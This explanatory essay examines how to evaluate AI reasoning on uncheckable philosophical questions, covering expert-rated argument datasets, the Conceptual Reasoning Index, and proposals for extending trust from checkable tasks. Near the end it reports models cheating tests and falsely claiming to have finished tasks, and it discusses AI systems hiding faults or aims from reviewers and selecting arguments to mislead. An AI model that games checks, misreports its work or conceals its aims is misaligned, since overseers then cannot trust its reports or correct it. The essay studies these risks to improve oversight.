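Agreement among models would be better evidence if it went against what they had read. Suppose most of the literature treats manipulation as trickery, and models from five companies all reject this and give the same new counterexample. Copying from the literature would not explain their agreement, though a shared flaw in their reasoning might. It also helps if the systems reason in different ways. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building some that trust intuitions about cases and others that prefer simple theories. Agreement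 between those two kinds would be more surprising than agreement between two systems of the same kind.

The company could also choose models whose errors are less alike. Tieman and Markou estimated how many patterns two models' replies share by measuring how much space a file-compression program saves when it compresses them together. Pairs that shared fewer patterns made the same mistakes less often on ten unrelated tests. The chance-corrected rate of shared mistakes fell from 0.17 among pairs that shared the most patterns to 0.09 among those that shared the fewest. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared mistakes in this way, so two models that phrase a philosophical view differently may still make the same mistakes.

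### Models that have not read the answer

If a model rediscovers an idea it has never read, it cannot have copied it, but it is hard to be sure that a modern model has not read something. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. For each, the model had to pick which of two proposals reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, and 48% of the time, no better than chance, when meaningless labels replaced them. The exception was relativity, where the model was always right because it could recognize the formula whatever letters were used.

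The experiment had only 60 trials in each condition, but it shows how easily a model's recall can be mistaken for insight. Replacing the names in a philosophical argument might not prevent recognition either. A model could recognize Gettier's argument from the stopped clock, just as it recognized relativity from the algebra.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to forget does not reliably work. Some researchers have therefore trained new models only on old texts. One of the largest is Talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026), which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Its makers avoided using modern AI to read the scanned pages because it might have added modern facts.

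Later knowledge can still get into the training data, for instance through a new introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks. Researchers can ask a model about events after its cutoff date, which it should not be able to describe. They can also measure how improbable descriptions of events from each year are under the model. For the paper's models, this improbability began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, as it should.

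Another project goes further by giving a model evidence that its sources could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model built from texts written before 1900. Its developer showed it results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, and rewarded it for reasoning about why the old physics failed. This is only partly rediscovery, because the developer knew which results had led to modern physics and the rewards could have pushed the model towards the right answer.

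Someone could run a similar experiment in philosophy by asking models with no access to Gettier's paper whether knowledge is justified true belief, and counting how many find a counterexample. Talkie's training texts stop before both Gettier's paper and Russell's stopped clock, but Russell had already published a similar case in *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. In that case, someone correctly believes that the last prime minister's name began with B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour, when the last prime minister was actually Campbell-Bannerman. The researchers would therefore have to search the training texts for every version of the idea.

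To study the concept of manipulation, researchers could train models on data that excludes the philosophical literature on the subject but keeps the novels, letters and news reports in which people accuse each other of manipulation. If several of these models gave equivalent definitions, they would not be repeating a theory they had read, though they might share a mistake from the remaining sources. Few companies would train a model from scratch to settle one definition, and a model small enough to be cheap might not reason well enough for its answer to be useful evidence.

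### Using models to search instead of vote

A simpler step is to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap. The company could test two models on the definitions with deliberate faults that it has already collected. If each model misses 30% of the faults and their mistakes are independent, we would expect both to miss the same fault only 9% of the time. If both miss the same 25% of the faults, the correlation is (0.25 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.76, and the second model catches only 5 of every 30 faults that the first one misses. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check with a small set of trusted answers before relying on a vote.

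Adding a weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes from the others. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than before, but the three best models did better by themselves, at 93.3%.

The company may gain more by asking the models for counterexamples than by asking them to vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of that was luck, since fifteen guesses will often include the right option. On a legal exam, nobody can tell which model to believe without already knowing the answer. But people can judge a counterexample for themselves,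 so a good one from a single model outweighs approval from the other fourteen.

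## Rating arguments when the answer is unknown

People can often judge a counterexample without knowing which definition is right. Some researchers think this holds for arguments in general, so experts who disagree about free will could still agree on which arguments about it are good. If that is true, researchers can measure how well AI systems reason about conceptual questions, and perhaps train them to reason better, without knowing the answers.

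### Why arguments may be easier to judge than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues (2025) claim that on philosophical issues people can evaluate an argument with less dispute than its conclusion, especially if they see the argument alongside the others in the debate. They also claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most total welfare. Bob could object that our intuitions about what is right depend on more than consequences. Most of us would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Or he could object that utilitarianism stops giving sensible answers when the amounts of welfare are infinite.

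People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on much about Bob's two objections to Alice. Both are reasonable if she has not already answered them. The infinity objection hardly matters if she limited her claim to finite cases. The trolley objection challenges something more central to her view, but it will always depend on intuitions, whereas Bob can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute.

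Cooper and colleagues admit that they cannot easily justify their view theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few big debates, yet both sides often regard the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

People can agree that an argument is important but disagree about how strong it is. Philosophers on all sides take the zombie argument seriously, for example, without agreeing on whether it succeeds. Myside bias is another reason to doubt people's ratings of an argument's strength, because it leads them to judge evidence partly by whether they already agree with the conclusion. Researchers can measure whether trained experts do better.

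### The dataset and its rubric

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). By August 2026 it contained 560 position texts (passages defending some view) and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings in all (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The topics include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of AI.

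The team took position texts from books, blogs, online forums and students' philosophy coursework, and wrote some themselves. Language models wrote other position texts and many of the objections. To find difficult cases, the team generated many objections and kept some that the best AI judges disagreed on and some that those judges rated highly, whether or not the judges were right.

A rater gives each objection seven scores between 0 and 1.

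| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection states is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can tell exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
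| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying an objection's strength by its centrality gives roughly the share of a reader's belief that the objection should remove. If the product is 0.25, a reader who had been fully convinced by the text should now be 75% convinced. An objection that completely refutes a side remark has a strength of 1 but a centrality near 0, so it should barely change the reader's belief.

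Cooper and colleagues included several rules that limit the influence of a rater's own opinions. Raters give no strength to the objection that most philosophers reject the view, because only reasons about the matter itself count. They give a low score to an objection that only expresses disagreement. If the text is ambiguous, they should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the objection does worst. They must also credit an objection they already knew as if they were seeing it for the first time.

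### An objection that fails

Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. One position text offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the text, both premises are purely descriptive. One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believed that nobody has any moral obligations could still accept the premise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the same objection 0.9, on the grounds that the content of her belief brings a moral claim into the premise.

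Another objection is that the "ought" comes in through premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The three experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both objections conclude that the argument fails, so the experts cannot have rated them by their conclusions. But this case is easy, because mistaking a report of a belief for the belief itself is close to a logical error, and a careful reader can spot it without any view about ethics. Few objections to a definition of manipulation can be judged this way. If a critic objects that the AI's definition leaves out sulking, the objection is only as strong as the rater's own sense that sulking is manipulation.

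### How closely the raters agreed

To see how much the ratings depend on who gives them, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 objections to 19 texts, and two more people rate some of them. The raters first worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

The researchers measured the gap between each person's ratings and the group's final average. The difference in overall ratings makes up half of this measure, and the other scores make up the rest.

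| Ratings | Gap from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

The raters therefore agreed with one another more closely than GPT-5 agreed with them, even before the raters had talked. Most of the large disagreements came from reading the text or the objection differently, and the raters reduced nearly all of them to differences of 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether an objection's conclusion was right came to agree closely on how strong the objection was. This is direct evidence, though from only one case, that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion.

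The figures after discussion probably overstate the agreement. Each person's ratings are part of the average, and eight hours of discussion can move colleagues' ratings closer for social reasons as well as good ones. Emery Cooper's ratings are somewhat reassuring. Before the discussion, she rechecked nearly all of them without seeing the others' ratings, although she could see those of AI judges. Her gap fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so more careful reading produced much of the improvement.

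Three disagreements remained large. One was over an objection to a text claiming that poverty does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the objection 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The four raters differed over how compelling they found the comparison, and no rule in the rubric could settle that.

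### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team combined LMCA with two other tests into a single score for language models, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. They want to measure how well models can help with AI safety questions that nobody can test. Cooper points out, for example, that people have to reason about AI systems more capable than any human, with no earlier cases to learn from, and may have to get some decisions right the first time.

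LMCA makes up 60% of the index. A model rates the objections, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that ranked and spaced the objections exactly as the experts did would score 100. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the scores.

ACCoRD, which makes up 20% of the index, tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. Researchers ask separate copies of the model for related probabilities or preferences. If one copy gives a 60% probability that AI systems will be conscious by 2050, and another gives a 70% probability that they will be both conscious by then and legally protected, the answers break the laws of probability. Models generated close to 14,000 such tests of 18 kinds, and the index uses the 567 that the team checked by hand.

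The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. They cover situations where someone has accurately predicted your choice or you are dealing with copies of yourself. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone, and an open box beside it holds $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both, so the team put questions like this in a separate set of 130 that do not count towards the score.

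The scored questions have answers that the team considers objectively correct. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one from a similar set, in which Alice is about to face a version of the problem with transparent boxes and could buy a sleep mask. If seeing $1 million would make her take both boxes, a good predictor will have left the money out, so she may do better not to look. Random guessing gets 40% of the DTBench questions right, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

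Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index in August 2026, at 73.6. The team estimated the ceiling at about 91 because experts don't always agree with one another, so even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on LMCA (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year.

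The index is a mixed measure of conceptual reasoning because two of its parts have decisive checks. Anyone can verify that two probabilities are inconsistent, and experts agree on the answers to the DTBench questions. Models get nearly all the DTBench questions right, but even the best are still well below the ceiling on LMCA, where experts have only their judgment. In the 2025 paper, letting models reason at length before answering made little difference to their ratings on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues suspected that companies had trained this skill mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it did not carry over.

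### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model to rate objections as the experts do. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to rate each objection with a single digit from 0 to 9, and trained it to put most of its probability near the expert's rating. They took the model's rating to be the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one.

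They then tested the model on objections it had not seen. Their measure counts how often a judge ranks two objections to the same text in the wrong order, with more weight on mistakes where the expert had rated the two far apart. They repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the data, and the trained model did better than the original every time. It closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In one division the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and training for four times as long reduced it to 0.053, using only 262 rated objections.

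Most of the gain came from recognizing bad objections. In one test set, the expert rated 58 model-written objections 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge rated 29% of these 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the equally bad objections written by people. The trained judge rated none of either kind that high.

The untrained judge may have been impressed by the fluent style of AI writing. The comparison exaggerates this effect, since the team chose some of the model-written objections because AI judges overrated them. Training could have taught the judge to distrust that style without understanding the arguments any better. To test this, the researchers had the objections reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage. It also kept its advantage on Mandarin translations after the longer training, but the results were less consistent after the shorter training.

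So the judge had learned more than the wording, but rewording doesn't remove other clues, such as how many points an objection makes. Cooper and colleagues had warned that models might do well on LMCA without understanding it, since the team's own long objections were almost always strong. A better test would use new objections, with people writing half of the bad ones and models writing half of the good ones.

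The researchers want to use judges like this to train models to argue better. They expect those models to find weaknesses in the judge, as models trained for human approval can learn to exploit their reviewers.

*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that this kind of improvement would be dangerous, because current AI systems are safe largely due to being relatively bad at conceptual reasoning, and improving this ability would help misaligned systems start scheming.

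### Whose judgment the scores measure

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The other raters gave fewer than 700 of the 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the objections have only her rating. If the objection about the person born without legs had been one of these, her 0.35 would have been treated as its correct score. A model that rated it 0.75, in line with the other three experts, would have lost marks.

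Adding raters from the same circle would help only a little. Cooper and three of the other raters all work on conceptual reasoning at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and have probably read many of the same authors on decision theory and AI risk. If the errors of four raters had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the four would be equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent raters. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of raters might have produced more disagreement over intuitions. They could test this by recruiting philosophers who have published on opposite sides of a question and checking whether these raters agree as closely across the two sides as within each.

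Experts' standards may also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymized answers to philosophical questions. As they became more familiar with AI and more aware of its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. They may have learned to notice real faults, or they may have raised their standards because a machine had met them. The same could happen with LMCA, whose raters do not see who wrote an objection but can often tell when a model did.

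A high score on LMCA means a model agrees with these experts, including where they are wrong. Suppose all the raters wrongly thought that manipulation always involves a trick. They would give a low rating to the objection that the AI's definition leaves out sulking, and a model that did the same would score well. A model that correctly rated the objection highly would score worse, and the company would conclude it was the poorer judge. The estimated ceiling does not help, because the team calculated it from how much the experts disagree with one another, so shared mistakes do not lower it. Models approaching 85 will therefore be harder to rank, since the ratings cannot distinguish a model that is better than the experts from one that is slightly worse.

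The consistency test does not depend on the experts' opinions, but a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. A model passes if it gives a 95% probability to the claim that sulking is never manipulation and 5% to its negation, and it also passes if those probabilities are reversed. The test is much more useful for detecting unreliable reasoning. If a model's answers about manipulation contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the company has good reason not to rely on the model for that topic.

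The company can still use the ratings to screen models. Before asking a model to look for faults in the definition, the company could have it rate objections that experts have already rated, and drop the model if it rates bad ones highly. This would remove judges like the untrained Qwen model. Strong models recognize bad objections fairly reliably, as Opus 4.5 did in the Counterexample Game.

### Whether good arguments add up

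Cooper and colleagues' other claim, that rating arguments helps people reach the right conclusion, has much less evidence. They point out that people usually construct and weigh arguments when they form a view on a philosophical topic. But philosophers have done this for centuries without agreeing on most of the big questions.

Arguments are hard to rate partly because the strength of one depends on others. One LMCA text claims that choosing an embryo because the child will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One objection is that choosing the embryo harms nobody, since the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for the principle behind it. The raters had to decide whether to count those problems against the objection. They tried to strike a balance but did not always agree on it.

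We also can't simply multiply the effects of separate objections, because they may depend on the same assumption. Suppose one critic objects that the AI's definition of manipulation leaves out sulking, another objects that it leaves out nagging, and raters decide that each objection alone should halve our belief in the definition. Multiplying would leave a quarter of the original belief. But both objections assume that emotional pressure can be manipulation, so the second probably adds little. People who accept that assumption were probably convinced by the first objection, and the rest will reject both.

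*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros to keep track of such connections. Pensatura currently deals with philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and people or AI systems can object to that claim as well as to the premises. It uses Lean to check arguments that someone has formalized and includes tools for assessing probabilities. A record like this would show the company that the objections about sulking and nagging share an assumption. But any probability calculated from it would cover only the arguments that someone had entered.

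Even if every rating is right, a conclusion can be wrong because an argument is missing. A panel in 1960 could have correctly rated every published argument about whether knowledge is justified true belief and still endorsed the definition, because Gettier had not yet published his objection. The company may likewise be missing an objection to the AI's definition. If the known objections leave it 70% confident in the definition, but there is a 30% chance that someone will later find a decisive one, its confidence should be at most about 49% (0.7 × 0.7).

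The risk is greater if the AI that wrote the definition also supplies the arguments. It could offer thirty good arguments in favour and five weak objections. A panel that rated all thirty-five correctly would still have a false picture of the debate, because the AI chose the arguments. The company should therefore get objections from people and systems that had no part in writing the definition.

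It could also estimate how many objections are missing, with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search separately for serious objections. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's objections, so it has probably found about half of all the objections, which suggests a total of about 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious objections, which makes their searches look more thorough than they were. The estimate also leaves out any objection that neither team could have thought of.

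## Extending trust from checkable questions to uncheckable ones

When people can't judge a claim themselves, they often go by the record of whoever made it. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can find out how often the doctor's earlier diagnoses were right. A company that can't tell whether an AI's definition of manipulation is correct could look at how well the AI does on questions with known answers.

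Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could try to follow its claims, or you could look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most people do some of both. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. A superintelligent suspect probably could, so the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

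Three proposals would use checkable questions to learn which AI systems or evaluation methods deserve trust on uncheckable ones. All three work only if the systems or methods that do well on checkable questions also do well on uncheckable ones.

### Testing the methods of evaluation first

Carlsmith's plan has three stages:

1. Automate the alignment research that experiments can test. He is fairly optimistic about this, because people have a good record of judging such work and because experiments on AI systems run at the speed of computers.
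2. Use this automated labour to run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating research.
3. Use the ways that work to evaluate, and so to automate, conceptual alignment research.

Carlsmith most wants to test methods called "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. Other methods break a hard question into easier ones. Nobody knows how far such help can go. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they watched AI systems debate it.

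He suggests several ways to find out:

- **Known answers.** One AI argues for the true answer and another for a false one, and researchers record how often a judge who began in ignorance ends up with the truth.
- **Results kept out of training.** Developers withhold recent results in string theory from an AI, and physicists from other fields then try to reproduce the results with its help.
- **Planted errors.** Researchers write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and see whether AI help lets them do better.
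- **Simulated societies.** An AI predicts what will happen in a simulated civilization, and researchers then run the simulation to see.

Researchers could also study how an AI behaves as questions get harder. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get evidence about how it would do on level 3.

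Carlsmith argues that automating conceptual research without first doing a great deal of it may not be circular, because you might not need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can do conceptual research won't take purely conceptual advances, though he doesn't rule out that it will.

The company could run a version of these tests. It could give its panel an AI assistant and measure how many more planted faults the panel finds. It could also collect published philosophical definitions that were refuted after the assistant's training cutoff, and see whether the assistant finds the refutations.

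Going from easy questions to hard ones is less promising in conceptual alignment than in physics. A level 3 physics problem has an answer that better physicists could confirm, but informed people often disagree about the hardest cases of manipulation. An AI's success on cases where everyone agrees is little evidence of what it should do when people disagree.

### Choosing between ways of reasoning

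The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a different plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. It goes as follows:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning, or "epistemic constitutions". One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another prefers simple general theories even when they fit the data less closely.
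2. They test all the systems on questions whose answers people can verify, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put the unverifiable questions to the systems that did best.

Shulman also told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that progress must be possible on questions people usually leave to subjective judgment, because some people do better on them than others. This is convincing for forecasting, where we can identify the skilled people from their results, but for philosophy we would need another way to identify them.

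The tests in step 2 can only distinguish between rules that lead to different answers to verifiable questions. Suppose the system that trusts intuitions says that sulking is manipulation, and the one that prefers simple theories defends defining manipulation in terms of false beliefs. If they forecast equally well, the company has learned nothing about which to believe. If the second does better, the company has learned that simple theories are good at predicting events. But people have shaped the concept of manipulation through centuries of accusing one another, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be simple.

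Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions, but he thinks it is hard to see what could give us more assurance. A reader who commented on the post at Forethought, the research group that published it, disagreed, arguing that we should try to adjust for any such difference. A reply suggested also testing the systems on unverifiable questions where we are confident of the answer. For instance, a system would lose marks if it said that the person looking at the stopped clock knows the time. The reader also wanted to ask whether the rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That seems right, but it leaves part of the problem to human philosophers, who disagree about rules of reasoning too.

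### Letting each generation grade the next

The third proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog describes, is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and for the best systems to grade the next generation. It depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write. Most philosophers could tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing excellent work, though few could have matched it. If graders at every level have this ability, each generation can help make the next slightly better than itself.

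Another comment at Forethought asked why we should think recognizing good philosophy is easier. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the blogger for Forethought's podcast, was also sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

Before its training, the Qwen judge gave top marks to many of the worst AI-written objections. This is some evidence that a weak grader on the ladder could easily make the same mistake about a stronger system that writes fluently. Expert ratings corrected the judge, but the ladder is meant to extend beyond the level that human experts can rate.

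Mistakes can also build up. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a fault in its taste, such as liking clever definitions too much, that later generations inherit. The chance that no generation has acquired such a fault is about 60% after ten generations (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% after twenty.

Researchers could test the ladder on people before relying on it. First-year students would grade essays by final-year students, who would grade essays by doctoral students, and so on up to professors. Experts could then judge whether the marks still matched the essays' quality at each step.

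The company's trouble starts with the later generations. The tenth might define manipulation in terms that no philosopher has used before, and the ninth might rate the definition highly. The company couldn't tell whether the definition was a great advance or the result of accumulated faults.

### Evidence that ability carries over

More capable models have mostly been better at judging philosophical arguments. In results Cooper and colleagues published in 2025, random guessing gave a ranking error of 0.173, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.158, GPT-4.1 scored 0.127 and GPT-5 scored 0.080. This is encouraging, but these models differ in many ways, so we can't credit the improvement to training on checkable tasks.

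Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning comes closer to isolating the effect of that training, because companies developed extended reasoning largely by training models on mathematics and programming. The 2025 paper includes ten such comparisons, though a few are between closely related models rather than versions of the same one. Extended reasoning lowered the error in six, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest gap was 0.015, which is within the margin of error.

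Newer models seem to gain more from reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning cut the error of Claude Opus 4.8 by about a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. The smaller Qwen 3.6-27B improved only from 0.108 to 0.100. But these tests compared reasoning with no reasoning at all, whereas in 2025 a model without extended reasoning could still write out an analysis before giving its ratings, as Claude Opus 4 did when it misjudged the objection about Aunt Dahlia. So the new figures may show only that some reasoning is better than none, not that the long reasoning that companies train on mathematics now helps with philosophy.

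General ability also doesn't determine how well a model does on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many general tests, but none was its company's best on the index. Cooper and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by METR, which tests AI agents. The report found that agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts, although they reportedly did exceptionally well on problems where progress is easy to check.

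Some ability carries over, but less than the models' mathematical ability would suggest. The small Qwen model improved a great deal after training on a few hundred expert ratings, which its developers take as a sign that models have more conceptual ability than they normally use. If they are right, training on rated arguments may bring out more of that ability than further training on mathematics would.

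### Whether anyone can measure the transfer

Bowkis and colleagues raise a problem that more experiments may not solve. They call the work we want an AI to do the true task, and the easier task we train it on the training proxy. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Skill at the proxy could well carry over to the true task. But to measure how much carries over, we would have to grade the AI on the true task, and we use a proxy only because we can't do that.

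Writing has no formal check, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people judge it well and that models improved at it by training on those judgments. It is therefore a poor example of skill moving from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, though people sometimes cite it as one.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about how AI systems generalize to predict, without measuring it, whether good performance on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones, or they could get better at evaluating answers to the uncheckable questions themselves. Carlsmith wants experiments on both approaches. Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same experiments, including tests on work that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and on research problems solved after a model's training data ended. They disagree with him mostly about how much such experiments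 would prove.

The company can't measure how well its evaluation method works for manipulation, but it can measure how much the method's success varies across other concepts. Suppose a panel with an AI assistant looks for planted faults in definitions of twenty other concepts, such as bribery and negligence. If the panel finds between 85% and 95% of the faults for every concept, a rate of 30% for manipulation would be surprising. If the rates range from 30% to 99%, the company could infer little about the rate for manipulation. Even consistently high rates would leave some doubt, because the company would have to choose concepts for which people agree on what counts as a fault. People don't agree on this for manipulation, which may make the method work less well there.

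In most fields, researchers can tolerate some mistakes of this kind because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a company may release it before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith makes a similar point by contrasting alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where researchers can usually try again after a failed training run.

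### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

Training an AI on human approval makes it harder to judge whether its reliability on checkable questions transfers to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes that survive this training to be concentrated where human reviewers are weakest.

We can see the effect in a simple example. Out of every 100 definitions an AI proposes, suppose 20 are right, 64 have a fault that the reviewers notice and 16 have a fault that they miss. The reviewers approve 36 definitions, of which 20 are right, or about 56%. The developers then train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts until it no longer proposes anything they reject. What happens to the reviewers' approval depends on what the AI now produces in place of the 64:

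| What replaces the 64 definitions with noticeable faults | Definitions approved | Approved definitions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definitions | 100 | 84% |
| Half correct definitions, half definitions with hidden faults | 100 | 52% |
| Definitions with hidden faults | 100 | 20% |

The reviewers see 100 good-looking definitions in every row. They also can't rely on their past success with planted faults, because they found 80% of those but would now find none of the AI's own faults. The company should therefore keep some reviewers' verdicts out of the AI's training and change the kinds of fault it plants.

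AI may also make some mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can infer the test's purpose from the filename.

They also report that such problems seem to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Those failures are easy to catch because the programs don't work. If no exact definition of manipulation fits how people use the word, the company has also set an impossible task, and an AI that claims to have completed it will be much harder to catch.

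Carlsmith would respond by examining how the work was produced as well as the work itself. We trust a colleague's research partly because we have reason to think they are trying to get it right. Researchers could look for similar evidence about an AI by studying its behaviour across many situations and developing tools that reveal its reasoning and aims. Carlsmith warns that an AI hiding its aims could distort the evidence from its behaviour, and perhaps from the tools too.

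### What makes a philosophical answer correct

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks we lack something more basic, an account of what philosophers are doing when they get things right. We understand fairly well what mathematicians are doing when they prove things. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what we do with questions for which we have no established method. The search for an account of how philosophy works is called metaphilosophy.

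He compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its answer at any time. Suppose such a machine is used to find out whether a computer program ever stops. It can write "no", start running the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. The final answer will always be correct. But as long as the machine shows "no", we can't tell whether that answer is final. Philosophers also keep revising their answers as new arguments appear, so even if they eventually settle on the truth, they may not know when they have.

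We might hope to train an AI to imitate good philosophers without understanding how they do it. Dai divides what philosophers do into three parts:

- They propose new ideas and arguments.
- They evaluate ideas and arguments.
- They change how they do both as a result of what they have considered.

An AI might learn to evaluate arguments from examples such as expert ratings of objections, and developers could then have it search for the argument that scores highest. But Dai thinks there are too few examples from which to learn how people come up with good ideas. The way a philosopher's thinking changes is mostly invisible. When Frank Jackson rejected his own argument against physicalism, readers could see his new position but not everything that had changed in his mind. An AI that imitates human thinking but misses these hidden changes might reach different conclusions from the ones people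 would eventually have reached, and we would have no good way of knowing.

One reply to Dai's post proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning they had not seen. If the models kept accepting each other's answers as they improved, we could gain confidence in them. The objection was that this would miss errors we didn't know to test for, including whole classes of undiscovered philosophical problems. For example, a test of reasoning about knowledge written in 1960 probably would not have included a question like Gettier's.

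Dai's standard would be too strict for mathematics. People relied on calculus for well over a century before anyone could explain why it worked, and they were right to. But they could compare its results with the movements of comets. His demand for an explanation is much more reasonable where no such comparison is possible.

He discussed on Forethought's podcast whether AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind in philosophy compared with programming, mathematics and science. If they do, an AI will be able to prove theorems about manipulation long before it, or anything else, can tell whether the theorems' definition of manipulation is the right one.

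### Good reasoning from wrong starting points

Reflective equilibrium can leave people consistent but wrong, and Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the same could happen to an AI that starts from bad intuitions. He also allows that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case getting better at philosophy would not lead them to agree.

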